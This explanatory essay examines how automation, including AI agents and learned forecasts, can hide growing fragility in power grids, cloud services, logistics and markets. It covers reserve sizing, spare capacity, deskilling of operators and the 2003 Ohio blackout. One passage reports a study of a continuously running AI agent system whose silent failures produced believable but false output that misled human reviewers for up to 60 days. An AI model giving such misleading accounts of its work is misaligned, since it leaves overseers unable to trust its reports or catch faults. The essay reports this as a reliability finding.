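# How AI-automated operations could hide growing fragility in infrastructure

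## What does it mean for automation to hide fragility?

Power grids, cloud computing services, delivery networks and financial markets depend on automatic controls that correct small faults before anyone notices them. A relay disconnects a short-circuited power line, a cloud platform restarts a crashed program, and warehouse software reorders stock before a shelf runs empty. These controls prevent a great deal of harm. But since at least the early 1980s, automation researchers have described how silently correcting small faults can let a system drift towards a large failure while its record of faults improves. This combination is called *masking*. *Fragility* means how easily a disturbance turns into a large failure.

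A control room's log might list 1,000 faults one year, 200 a few years later and ten this year. Its managers would have good reason to be pleased, but the log lists only the faults that reached a person. It omits how many faults the software corrected, what each correction used up (a spare server, a reserve generator) and whether the corrected faults shared a cause. It also doesn't show whether the staff could still run the system by hand after years of not having to.

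### What a fault count measures

Reliability is how consistently a system delivers the service its users expect. Power engineers usually divide it into adequacy, which means having enough supply to meet demand even during ordinary outages, and operating reliability, which means staying up through sudden events such as a short circuit. Robustness is the ability to withstand a disturbance without losing function. A grid that loses a major line but keeps every customer connected is robust to that loss. Resilience is a broader concept, which *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI and robots in critical infrastructure, describes as the capacity to absorb shocks, recover and adapt. A grid that loses power in a hurricane and restores it within a day may be resilient even though it was not robust.

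A low fault count is decent evidence of reliability in ordinary conditions but much weaker evidence of robustness or resilience, because a year without a severe disturbance doesn't test either one.

Averages can also hide tail risk, the probability and size of rare, very large losses. Suppose one utility cuts off its customers for an hour every year, while another has 99 faultless years and then a 100-hour blackout. Over the century, both average one hour a year. Expected shortfall is a standard measure that averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst one per cent of years, it is one hour for the first utility and 100 hours for the second.

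*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this measure to fleets of AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In one of its cases, the agents write and deploy code, and all run on the same underlying model. In the paper's equations, the expected shortfall of average harm levels off above zero as agents are added. If the agents also react to one another with strength λ, this floor is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. The paper's worked cases use illustrative parameters, so they show how a shared cause could keep tail risk high, but not how high it is in any real fleet.

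How far a fault spreads depends largely on how tightly coupled the system's parts are. Parts are tightly coupled when they respond to each other so fast, and with so little slack, that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen connect AI in infrastructure to what safety researchers call "normal accidents", in which small internal disruptions spread through a network of dependencies and grow into a system-wide outage. Electricity and communications are often the hubs through which such failures escalate.

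Tight coupling can increase the damage one fault does without causing more faults, so the fault log may not reveal the added risk. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes P(F), the probability of a failure, from P(H | F, A), the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation A. The paper argues that existing frameworks for AI risk concentrate on P(F) and largely neglect P(H | F, A). In a hypothetical case, automation cuts P(F) to a tenth of its old value but makes each remaining failure twenty times as likely to cause harm. If the size of the harm stays the same, expected harm doubles even though the fault log shows a tenth as many failures.

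### Three conditions for masking

Masking occurs when three things are true together:

1. The number of visible faults falls.
2. The risk of a large failure rises, or nobody measures it.
3. The same automation contributes to both.

Two imaginary cloud services illustrate the definition. Each has 1,000 faults a year, of which automation absorbs 990, and each starts the year with 20 spare servers. In service A, the software moves work from a broken server to a spare, repairs the broken server and returns it to the pool. Service B runs the same routine, but about one repair in fifty fails without raising an alarm and the server never returns, so B loses about 20 servers over the year, as many as it had spare.

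| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faults that automation absorbs | 990 | 990 |
| Faults in the log | 10 | 10 |
| Spare servers in January | 20 | 20 |
| Spare servers in December | 20 | about 0 |
| Effect of losing 15 servers at once in December | Spares take over | Remaining servers must carry the extra load |

Service B meets the strong form of the definition because automation both shortened the log and used up the spares. Service A is sound, but if its managers do not count spares either, they cannot tell whether they are running Service A or Service B. Before automation, a technician went to the storeroom for every broken machine and would have seen the spares running out, but nobody makes that trip now. Automation has then removed evidence about the risk without increasing the risk, which is a weaker form of masking. If both services have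 always drawn their power from one substation on a flood plain, that is also a serious fragility, but it falls outside the definition because automation neither created nor hid it.

Every large system carries some risk that nobody has measured, so "nobody measures it" would be too broad a definition on its own. Requiring that automation contribute keeps the definition usable. If the technicians never looked at the shelf before the software was introduced, the software hid nothing from them. A claim of masking therefore needs a comparison with what people could see, or what margin they had, before the automation arrived.

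That comparison includes new dependencies. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how advanced AI changes security risks in infrastructure, points out that shared software, common models and synchronised automation can spread a failure between systems along paths that a map of physical connections does not show. If an operator adds such a system without updating the map, the map will not show the new risk.

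The idea is much older than AI. Engineers in fault-tolerant computing have long used the narrower term "fault masking" for designs that continuously compensate for errors so that the output stays correct. They normally add error detection, because masking alone can hide the gradual loss of the redundancy it depends on. In industrial control, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) said that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the change in a variable, so that the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. The paper concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

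*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it reached the limit of what it could correct. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. This is the strong form of masking on the scale of a single flight, because the corrections that hid the fault also used up the autopilot's remaining capacity to correct for it.

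A second incident in Norman's paper, from a 1987 safety report, fits the weaker form. An airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot held the aircraft level, which removed the most obvious sign of the leak. The crew caught the leak because the second officer noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

Norman's remaining case involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the landing. The first officer was used to the captain seldom answering and did not realise that anything was wrong. Norman uses the crash to argue that the problem is missing feedback, not automation itself. Accident rates had fallen as automation spread through airliners, and Norman accepts the usual view that automation helped to lower them. On his account, the remedy is an autopilot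 that reports when it is correcting more than usual.

This strong argument makes masking look like a design fault that engineers can fix. It probably holds for the 747, since an early report would have given the crew time to act while they still had a margin of control. It applies less well to service B, because a message that the spares have run out would make the problem visible again, but somebody would still have to pay for new servers.

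Cloud software has an everyday version of the same problem. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in running online services, gives the example of a payment program that keeps data in memory and never discards it. As memory fills, payments slow down, other programs retry their requests, and the retries slow the service further. Restarting the program may bring response times down for a while but leaves the fault in place, whereas withdrawing the faulty release removes it. A log that records only whether service returned would show both as equal successes.

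AI agents can also conceal a fault by producing believable but false output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents silent failures in one continuously running agent system, where they went undiscovered for between 13 hours and 60 days. People looking at the output found about 70% of them, and automated unit tests found almost none. Nearly every failure had a trigger, something that amplified it and something that concealed it. The study compares these failures with partial failures in ordinary cloud systems, where the failure detector receives no signal. In the agent system, people reading the output received a false one. The evidence comes from a single system, so the proportions may not apply to others.

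### Four kinds of automation

"Automation" covers very different machinery, and a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

Fixed rules act on conditions that an engineer wrote down in advance. They do most of the fast protective work in infrastructure, from the relays on a power line to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. According to Zhao and colleagues, Kubernetes continually compares the state its operators asked for with the actual state and acts to close the gap. Rules can also leave faults hidden. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, has used a rule-based check to find wrong prices in its real-time market. Most of the errors came from bad input data, and according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), some could stay undetected for more than six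 months. ERCOT was building a partly learned tool to replace the check, and early results suggested that the new tool found the causes of errors faster.

Learned forecasts are predictions from models fitted to data, and a person or another program decides how to act on them. ERCOT uses them to estimate how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. The main forecast averages the results of several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

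Learned controllers go further and choose the action themselves, but fewer examples are documented. Zhao and colleagues cite Narya, a cloud system that predicts failures and takes preventive steps to protect virtual machines, within a narrow set of permitted actions. ERCOT's paper lists reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, as a possible method for controlling voltage or restoring power after a blackout. The paper does not list it among the tools ERCOT had in operation.

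AI agents have spread fastest in cloud services, although research and company accounts differ on how much the agents are allowed to do. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advised a human, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could alter the service itself, both under tight restrictions. Commercial products offer more freedom. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure SRE Agent choose anything from recommendations that a person reviews to fully automated responses. Microsoft (2026) reports that the agent covers more than 3,000 of the company's internal services and has processed over 1.5 million incidents. Processing an incident does not necessarily mean mitigating it, and at the product's general release earlier in 2026, Microsoft counted 35,000 incidents that the agent had mitigated.

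Amazon sells a similar product, the AWS DevOps Agent, which became generally available in April (InfoQ, 2026). AWS published data from nine teams in Amazon's advertising business for April and May 2026. The average time to resolve an incident improved by 33%, while the number of incidents held steady. Users benefit from shorter waits, but we would expect the same pattern if the agents were restoring service faster without removing many underlying causes. Two months is too short a period to tell. On the scale that Zhao and colleagues use to grade evidence, deployment shows that people use a system. To show that it improves outcomes, researchers need a controlled comparison that measures harmful side effects as well as recovery. Two agents in their survey could make changes, and neither had been tested this way.

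Less public information is available on logistics and trading. Fixed rules are easy to find, such as reorder points in warehouse software and the price limits that halt trading on an exchange. Retailers forecast demand with learned models and trading firms fit models to prices, but companies in both sectors publish little about which programs act without approval, so outsiders cannot easily judge how far learned controllers and AI agents have spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risks, notes that markets, transport and supply chains already use extensive automation, and warns that reliance on similar systems can lead many firms to make the same decision at once. It adds that more automation need not make these sectors less stable, as long as firms keep redundancy, diversity and a working fallback.

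## Does automation use up spare capacity?

Service B, the imaginary cloud service described earlier, lost its spare servers by accident, because failed repairs raised no alarm. Organisations also give up spare capacity on purpose. When better forecasts or faster controls make a reserve look idle, managers can stop paying for it or start using it. Some safety researchers think this happens so regularly that they call it a law.

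### Why gains get spent

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organisation as a point moving inside a space whose three edges are bankruptcy, unbearable workloads and accidents. Managers push the point away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from unbearable workloads by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pushes tend to move it towards the accident edge. A safety campaign can push it back, but only while the campaign lasts.

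The drift is hard to notice in a system with several independent safeguards, because nothing happens when one lapses and the others still work. How close one team is to an accident then depends on which safeguards other teams have let lapse. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments and companies had made separate decisions about the ship's design, loading, passenger numbers and schedule. Each was trying to work cost-effectively, and none could see the whole system.

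The "law of stretched systems" states this drift as a general claim about technology. Woods (2002) writes in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", and that people use any improvement to work faster or do more. Woods traces the idea to Rasmussen and Lawrence Hirschhorn. Hollnagel (2018), another safety researcher, also credits Hirschhorn and applies the law to improvements made "for whatever reason".

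Applied to automation, the argument has four premises:

- Spare capacity costs money or effort.
- Automation makes some of it look unnecessary.
- The organisation spends the gain on lower costs or higher output instead of keeping it as margin.
- The capacity it gives up protected against something that automation did not remove.

Spare capacity is expensive, and the arithmetic below explains why better forecasts make it look unnecessary. Whether organisations then cut it, and whether they still needed what they cut, are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between companies.

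Most of the evidence is observational. Woods cites a review of military equipment that was meant to ease the burden on operators. Commanders used the equipment to demand more of them instead. Rasmussen cites accident investigations, and road-safety studies in which people adapted to anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths in ways that offset the intended benefit. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, so the theory is at least coherent, but a simulation can't show how often real organisations behave this way. The word "every" in the law therefore goes well beyond the evidence. It also makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a system with slack has not come under enough pressure yet.

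*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) argues that modern management and information systems let hospitals run more efficiently but removed the buffers that used to absorb surges. In one large American hospital, a surgical patient could not move to the recovery room because it was full. One patient there was waiting for an intensive-care bed. The patient in that bed was waiting for a ward bed, whose occupant was waiting for a relative to take him home. With a few empty beds, the relative's arrival time would not have affected surgery. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. The software involved was ordinary record-keeping and planning software, and Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that the field has few research results.

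### The reserve calculation

We can analyze power grids more exactly. A grid operator must keep supply and demand in balance, so it pays some power stations to stand ready in case its forecast is wrong. This standby capacity is the reserve, R. Let σ be the standard deviation of the forecast error.

Write the error in any hour as σX, where X describes the pattern of errors after dividing out their usual size. The operator wants the probability of an error larger than R to stay at some small value ε. An error exceeds R exactly when X exceeds R/σ. The operator therefore finds the number z that X exceeds with probability ε, and sets:

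R = zσ

If the errors follow a bell curve, z = 3 leaves about one hour in 740 uncovered, or roughly 12 hours a year.

If a learned model halves σ from 500 to 250 MW, the rule cuts the reserve from 1,500 to 750 MW. The number of uncovered hours stays the same, because R/σ is still 3, and the shortfalls in those hours are half as large on average. With half the reserve, the grid looks at least as reliable on ordinary days as it did before.

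Suppose also that a severe storm comes once in ten years and causes a 1,200 MW error, and that the new model predicts the storm no better than the old one did.

| | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Usual error, σ | 500 MW | 250 MW |
| Reserve, 3σ | 1,500 MW | 750 MW |
| Uncovered ordinary hours a year | about 12 | about 12 |
| Error in the storm | 1,200 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Result in the storm | 300 MW left over | 450 MW short |

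This is masking in the strong sense, because the same forecast improved the ordinary record and removed the margin needed in the storm. But the result depends on the storm error staying at 1,200 MW. The derivation assumed that X keeps its pattern, so large errors shrink in proportion to small ones. If that held, the storm error would fall to 600 MW and the smaller reserve would cover it. The smaller reserve is enough only if the new model cuts the storm error to 750 MW or less, a reduction of at least 37.5%. How learned forecasts perform in extreme weather is a separate empirical question.

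The bell curve makes the mistake easy to miss. An error of 1,200 MW is 4.8 times the new σ, and under a bell curve, errors would exceed that in less than one hour in a million. An operator who trusted the curve would expect to wait more than a century for an event that actually happens every ten years.

Using recent data can have a similar effect. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, now requires the regional centres that assess minimum reserves to use data from the previous 12 months, so that the data reflect "the most relevant and frequent system conditions". This helps when a grid is changing quickly, but a storm that happens about once every ten years will be missing from about nine in ten of these 12-month periods.

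### What grid operators have cut

Several European operators now adjust their reserves from day to day. N-SIDE, which supplied the Belgian operator Elia with software for this, says the traditional method is to choose one fixed volume that would have covered 99% of past imbalances. Bouso's *Dimensioning of balancing capacity*, also published by N-SIDE, reports that daily adjustment lowered the potential requirement in Elia's trial by up to 64 MW for shortages and 46 MW for surpluses.

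Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, began using forecasts and machine learning in live operation to size its reserves on 22 January 2025. DOI.dk's *New system will provide better forecasts and lower electricity bills* (2025) reports that Energinet had previously needed a constant 600 MW in eastern Denmark and 300 MW in the west. The new approach cut the total by 11%, to about 800 MW. Energinet estimated that it saved 1.1 million kroner in the first week, which would come to about 50 million a year out of the 2 to 2.5 billion it spends on such services. A new Nordic method for sizing reserves was introduced at the same time, so the forecasts may explain only part of the cut.

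Energinet's method raises the reserve when it predicts trouble, for instance around a large wind front, and lowers it in calm conditions, rather than applying a smaller σ to every hour. Gate 21's *Elektrificering i hovedstadsregionen* (2025), a Danish report on electrification, gives Energinet's figures for manually activated reserves, the largest type in eastern Denmark. The requirement for covering shortages ranged from 350 to 600 MW in 2025. The top of that range matches the old constant, which suggests that Energinet reduced its margin mainly in the hours it expected to be calm. This is much safer than reducing it in every hour. The remaining danger is that the forecast wrongly classes some hours as calm, and one week of savings cannot show how often that happens.

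Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has sponsored similar work. NESO says it aims to hold enough reserve to match its appetite for risk while minimising excess. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, a case study by the firm that built the learned model, projects that the model will save more than 300 MW of reserve in each half-hour once it goes live. Control room staff would see the risk they were running and could adjust the model's recommendation. NESO's *Regional Dynamic Reserve Setting* gives a figure of £368 million, but that covers a wider programme of changes to how NESO balances the grid.

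### Safety stock and servers

Logistics companies use almost the same formula. Safety stock is the inventory a warehouse holds in case demand exceeds the forecast before the next delivery. If the daily forecast errors are independent of each other, with standard deviation σ, and a delivery takes L days, the simplest rule is:

safety stock = zσ√L

A warehouse that sells 200 units a day, with σ = 100, L = 9 and z = 2, holds 600 spare units, enough for three days of normal sales. A learned forecast that halves σ cuts this stock to 300. If a port then closes and the next delivery arrives two days late, the warehouse needs 400 extra units. The original stock would have covered this with 200 units left, but the reduced stock is 100 units short. Better demand forecasts don't make port closures less likely. More elaborate versions of the rule include delivery delays, but they depend on how many long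 delays appear in the data.

Companies publish few before-and-after figures on safety stock. In one of the best-known cases, which predates the current wave of AI, Farasyn and colleagues reported in *Inventory Optimization at Procter & Gamble* (2011) that planners using mathematical inventory tools achieved $1.5 billion in cash savings in 2009. The tools were optimisation software that used explicit formulas, and the planners' coordination contributed to the savings, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of automation alone. It also doesn't measure whether the company became more exposed to a long disruption.

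Cloud companies save capacity by overcommitting servers, which means promising programs more computing power in total than the machines have. This works because programs rarely all peak together. Suppose that 100 programs each use four processor cores on average, with a standard deviation of one. Giving each program its own margin of three standard deviations takes 700 cores. If the programs vary independently, their combined standard deviation is only 10 cores, so a shared pool of 430 gives the same margin for the total, and the company can release the other 270. The smaller pool is only enough while the programs vary independently, and a shared cause can end that without warning. If an event such as breaking news drives up demand on all 100 programs at once, they may again need 700 cores.

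*Autopilot* (Rzadca et al., 2020) describes a Google system that sets limits on each program's computing resources, partly with learned models. Programs under its control left 23% of their allotted resources unused, compared with 46% for programs that people managed by hand. About a tenth as many programs had severe problems from running out of memory as under manual management. *Take It to the Limit* (Bashir et al., 2021) found that predicting the peak use of whole machines let Google overcommit them and gain 10–16% more usable processor capacity. These results suggest that less slack doesn't have to mean more failures. But they come from everyday operation, and overcommitted machines are most likely to run short when many programs need more capacity at once.

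Automatic scaling, which adds servers as traffic rises and removes them as it falls, also replaces standing capacity with a forecast or a fast response. It fails if traffic grows faster than new servers can start, or if every customer requests more servers from the same provider at once. Woods (2025) similarly argues in *Risks Out-of-Control* that AI agents and the people who work with them need to adapt before they reach saturation. In financial markets, standing buy and sell orders are a kind of spare capacity, but traders can withdraw them instantly.

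### Fewer small blackouts, more large ones

Grid simulations suggest that preventing small failures can make large ones more frequent. In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), Carreras, Dobson and colleagues simulated a grid over many years. Demand grew slowly, lines failed at random, and an overloaded line could trip and push its load onto others. After each blackout, the simulated engineers strengthened the lines involved. The researchers then tested measures against small blackouts, including one that stopped lines from tripping until several were overloaded. Small blackouts became rarer, but in some cases large ones became more frequent, probably because fewer small blackouts led to fewer repairs and upgrades, so the grid ran closer to its limits. The model used fixed rules and a simplified network, with no learned controls, so it shows that the effect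 is possible but not how common it is in real grids.

### The case for releasing capacity

Customers pay for idle capacity. A warehouse full of unsold goods ties up money, and a power station on standby may burn fuel without being needed. Energinet's savings go towards lower electricity bills, which is a good use for money that bought little protection on calm days. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary might be safer than demanding a large margin, because people under pressure will erode the margin unpredictably, but this argument holds only if the operator knows where the boundary is.

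Savings can also pay for better protection. In the storm example, the new forecast frees 750 MW of reserve. The operator could spend part of the saving on 450 MW of emergency supply for use only in severe storms. The grid would then survive the 1,200 MW error and still hold 300 MW less spare capacity than before.

Regulators can write the extreme case into the rule. If E is the largest error or equipment loss that the grid must survive, the reserve becomes the larger of zσ and E. The Netherlands has a rule of this kind. *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 22 januari 2026* (2026), a decision by the Dutch energy regulator ACM, requires the national grid operator to estimate its minimum reserve by three methods and use the highest result. One of the methods is deterministic, which normally means it covers a specified event, such as the loss of the largest power station, however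 rarely that event occurs. A better forecast cannot reduce the reserve below the amount needed to cover such an event.

Operators sometimes add margin voluntarily too, so not every system runs at its limit. Britain's Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which reviews NESO's advice on how much generating capacity the country should secure, supported NESO's decision to add a "risk premium" to the result of its usual calculation.

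We think this reply defeats the general objection to cutting reserves. A narrower worry remains about organisations that set their reserves based on ordinary errors, with no minimum for extreme ones and no record of what they gave up.

### Separating automation from demand growth

Spare capacity also shrinks when demand grows faster than supply. Suppose a region's power stations could once produce 5,000 MW more than peak demand, but five years later they can produce only 3,000 MW more. If peak demand grew by 1,500 MW and the owners closed a 500 MW station because better forecasts made it look unnecessary, automation accounts for a quarter of the 2,000 MW loss. The grid is equally fragile whatever the cause, but only that quarter could count as masking.

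For reserves, the clearest test is to calculate what the old rule would require under today's conditions and compare that with what the operator now holds. Energinet did this for its reserve purchases in its first week using the new method. Without this comparison, a trend over time can make the savings from automation look larger or smaller than they are. According to Gate 21, Energinet expects the manual reserve for shortages in eastern Denmark to range from 500 to 600 MW in 2028, so the lower end would rise even with the new method in place. Someone who looked only at the total might conclude that automation had stopped saving anything.

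Demand growth can also be a reason to automate. ERCOT says Texas needs more advanced ways of running its grid because demand and renewable power are growing. Thin margins and learned forecasts may therefore appear together without one causing the other. Automation can also increase demand. For example, a delivery company might accept more orders because better route planning lets it handle more parcels with the same vans. A fair comparison would count those extra orders as an effect of automation and leave out the orders that would have come anyway.

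## Do operators keep the skills to take over?

Control room operators' skill is also a kind of reserve. It costs money to maintain, nobody needs it on most days, and the fault log doesn't show how much is left. Operators use it during a *takeover*, when they take control after automation fails or hands over.

Suppose automation cuts the faults that reach a control room from 1,000 a year to ten. If 20 operators share the work equally, each goes from handling 50 faults a year to handling one every two years. The remaining faults are probably harder than average, because the software could not correct them.

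### Why practice fades

Bainbridge, a psychologist who drew on process plants and aircraft cockpits, gave the classic account of this problem. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches on ordinary days. Three things can then fade, and they need different remedies.

*Manual skill* is the ability to carry out a control action accurately. An experienced plant operator changes the output in a few smooth moves, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, a former expert may overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether swings in the output come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

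*Diagnostic skill* is the ability to work out what is wrong and find a response. It depends on knowledge that people gain mainly by acting and seeing what happens, and recall more easily the more they use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

*Awareness of the current state* means knowing what the system is doing now and where it is heading. Operators have to rebuild it every shift. Some operators who ran plants manually came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over within two minutes has no time to do this.

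People can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so close monitoring doesn't solve the problem. Operators depend on alarms instead, and somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. By the time operators have to take over, something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. The paper reports no new experiment, but later researchers have tested several steps in its argument.

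### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The automation used no learned models.

The pilots' hand flying held up fairly well. During the arrival phase, when they flew without the autopilot or its guidance display, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on five of 48 occasions, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worse at navigation. All 16 had once learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

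The researchers then secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument failures. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft approach a stall.

Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on full automation and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, or about 30% of the variation). This fits the idea that following along with the automation preserves skill. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and some people may be both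 less attentive and more error-prone in general.

Manual skill may be less durable than these results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and concluded that automation erodes fine control. The findings on diagnosis matter more for grid and cloud operators, because these operators act mostly through software commands and phone calls. They may also be less well rehearsed in taking over than pilots are.

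### Doctors and programmers who use AI

Evidence on learned models comes mainly from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

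Lost skill is only one possible explanation for the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been high partly by chance.

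The examinations done *with* AI are another reason for caution, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. In trials, such software usually raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so we suspect that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them were already doing worse without it.

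Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose their detection skills. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, which would mean they lost attention more than knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Researchers who followed endoscopists at a single centre from 2021 to 2023 reported that detection did not decline.

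Workers who start out with AI may never learn the skills to take over. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers on two tasks using a software library that was new to them. A random half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to an engineer's work during a cloud outage.

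How people used the assistant seemed to matter:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
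| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have chosen the better approaches. The experiment also gave people at most 35 minutes to work with the new library, which is very different from running a service for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a more general gap in the evidence. Experiments can measure learning but not across a whole workforce, while data on AI use cover the workforce but don't show who is learning. According to the paper, current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

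### Experiments closer to the control room

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the general claim that the more of a task automation takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The claim rests on the group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and ranked people's performance with each. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are exact opposites. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. Tau measures how consistent the pattern is, not how much performance falls. Only nine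 of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most of the 18 used students as participants.

The trade-off looked steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. If that holds in real control rooms, software that suggests a diagnosis and leaves the decision to a person should do less harm to operators' ability to take over than software that makes the decision itself.

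*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested the claim with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews followed computerised procedures with varying amounts of automation. With more automation, their awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was a valve in the plant, while the guidance software kept working. They add that the awareness test covered which readings mattered, not what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a real effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. The objection about the valve seems decisive to us, because the experiment doesn't test what crews do when the automation itself breaks. It does suggest that automation need not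 make crews worse at handling broken equipment.

Researchers also disagree about whether laboratory results apply to control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so simple tasks are a poor guide. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, confirmed some laboratory findings with expert operators in a complex control simulation, which offers some support for the view that such results do apply. Comparable experiments on grid and cloud operators are scarce, so much of what is known about them comes from accidents.

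### The silent alarms of 2003

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stalled. This was conventional software with a programming error, and the operators got no warning that it had stopped. When the server running it failed, the system automatically moved the stalled program to a backup server, which also failed. Support staff restarted the servers at 15:08 without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again.

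Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines touched trees and disconnected. Because no alarms sounded, the operators assumed the grid was fine, even as people outside the company phoned to report problems. The US–Canadian task force that investigated found no sign that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer trouble before 15:42. At 16:05 the loss of another line started a cascade that cut power to about 50 million people. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the cascade.

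The operators had 111 minutes between the alarm failure and the cascade, but took 88 of them to realise that anything was wrong with their computers. Their main problem was not knowing about the danger, and there is little reason to think they had forgotten how to disconnect customers. This was the weaker form of masking described earlier, because the silent alarms removed evidence of the danger but did not overload the lines.

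NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, now requires grid operators to have a monitor that alerts control-room staff if alarm processing fails. It also requires many of them to train for emergencies using simulation. The monitor addresses the failure of 2003, but it can't help an operator who misreads an alarm.

### How to measure readiness

A takeover succeeds only if the operator notices the problem, diagnoses it and acts before time runs out:

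t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(act) < t(available)

Unannounced simulator drills can measure, before a real emergency, how long operators take to bring a fault under control. Suppose the times in ten drills are 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 28 and 35 minutes. If operators have 20 minutes, two of the ten takeovers failed, even though the average was 12 minutes. A company should therefore report how often its operators run out of time as well as the average. Timing should start when the fault does, because timing from the first alarm would have left out the 88 minutes in Ohio.

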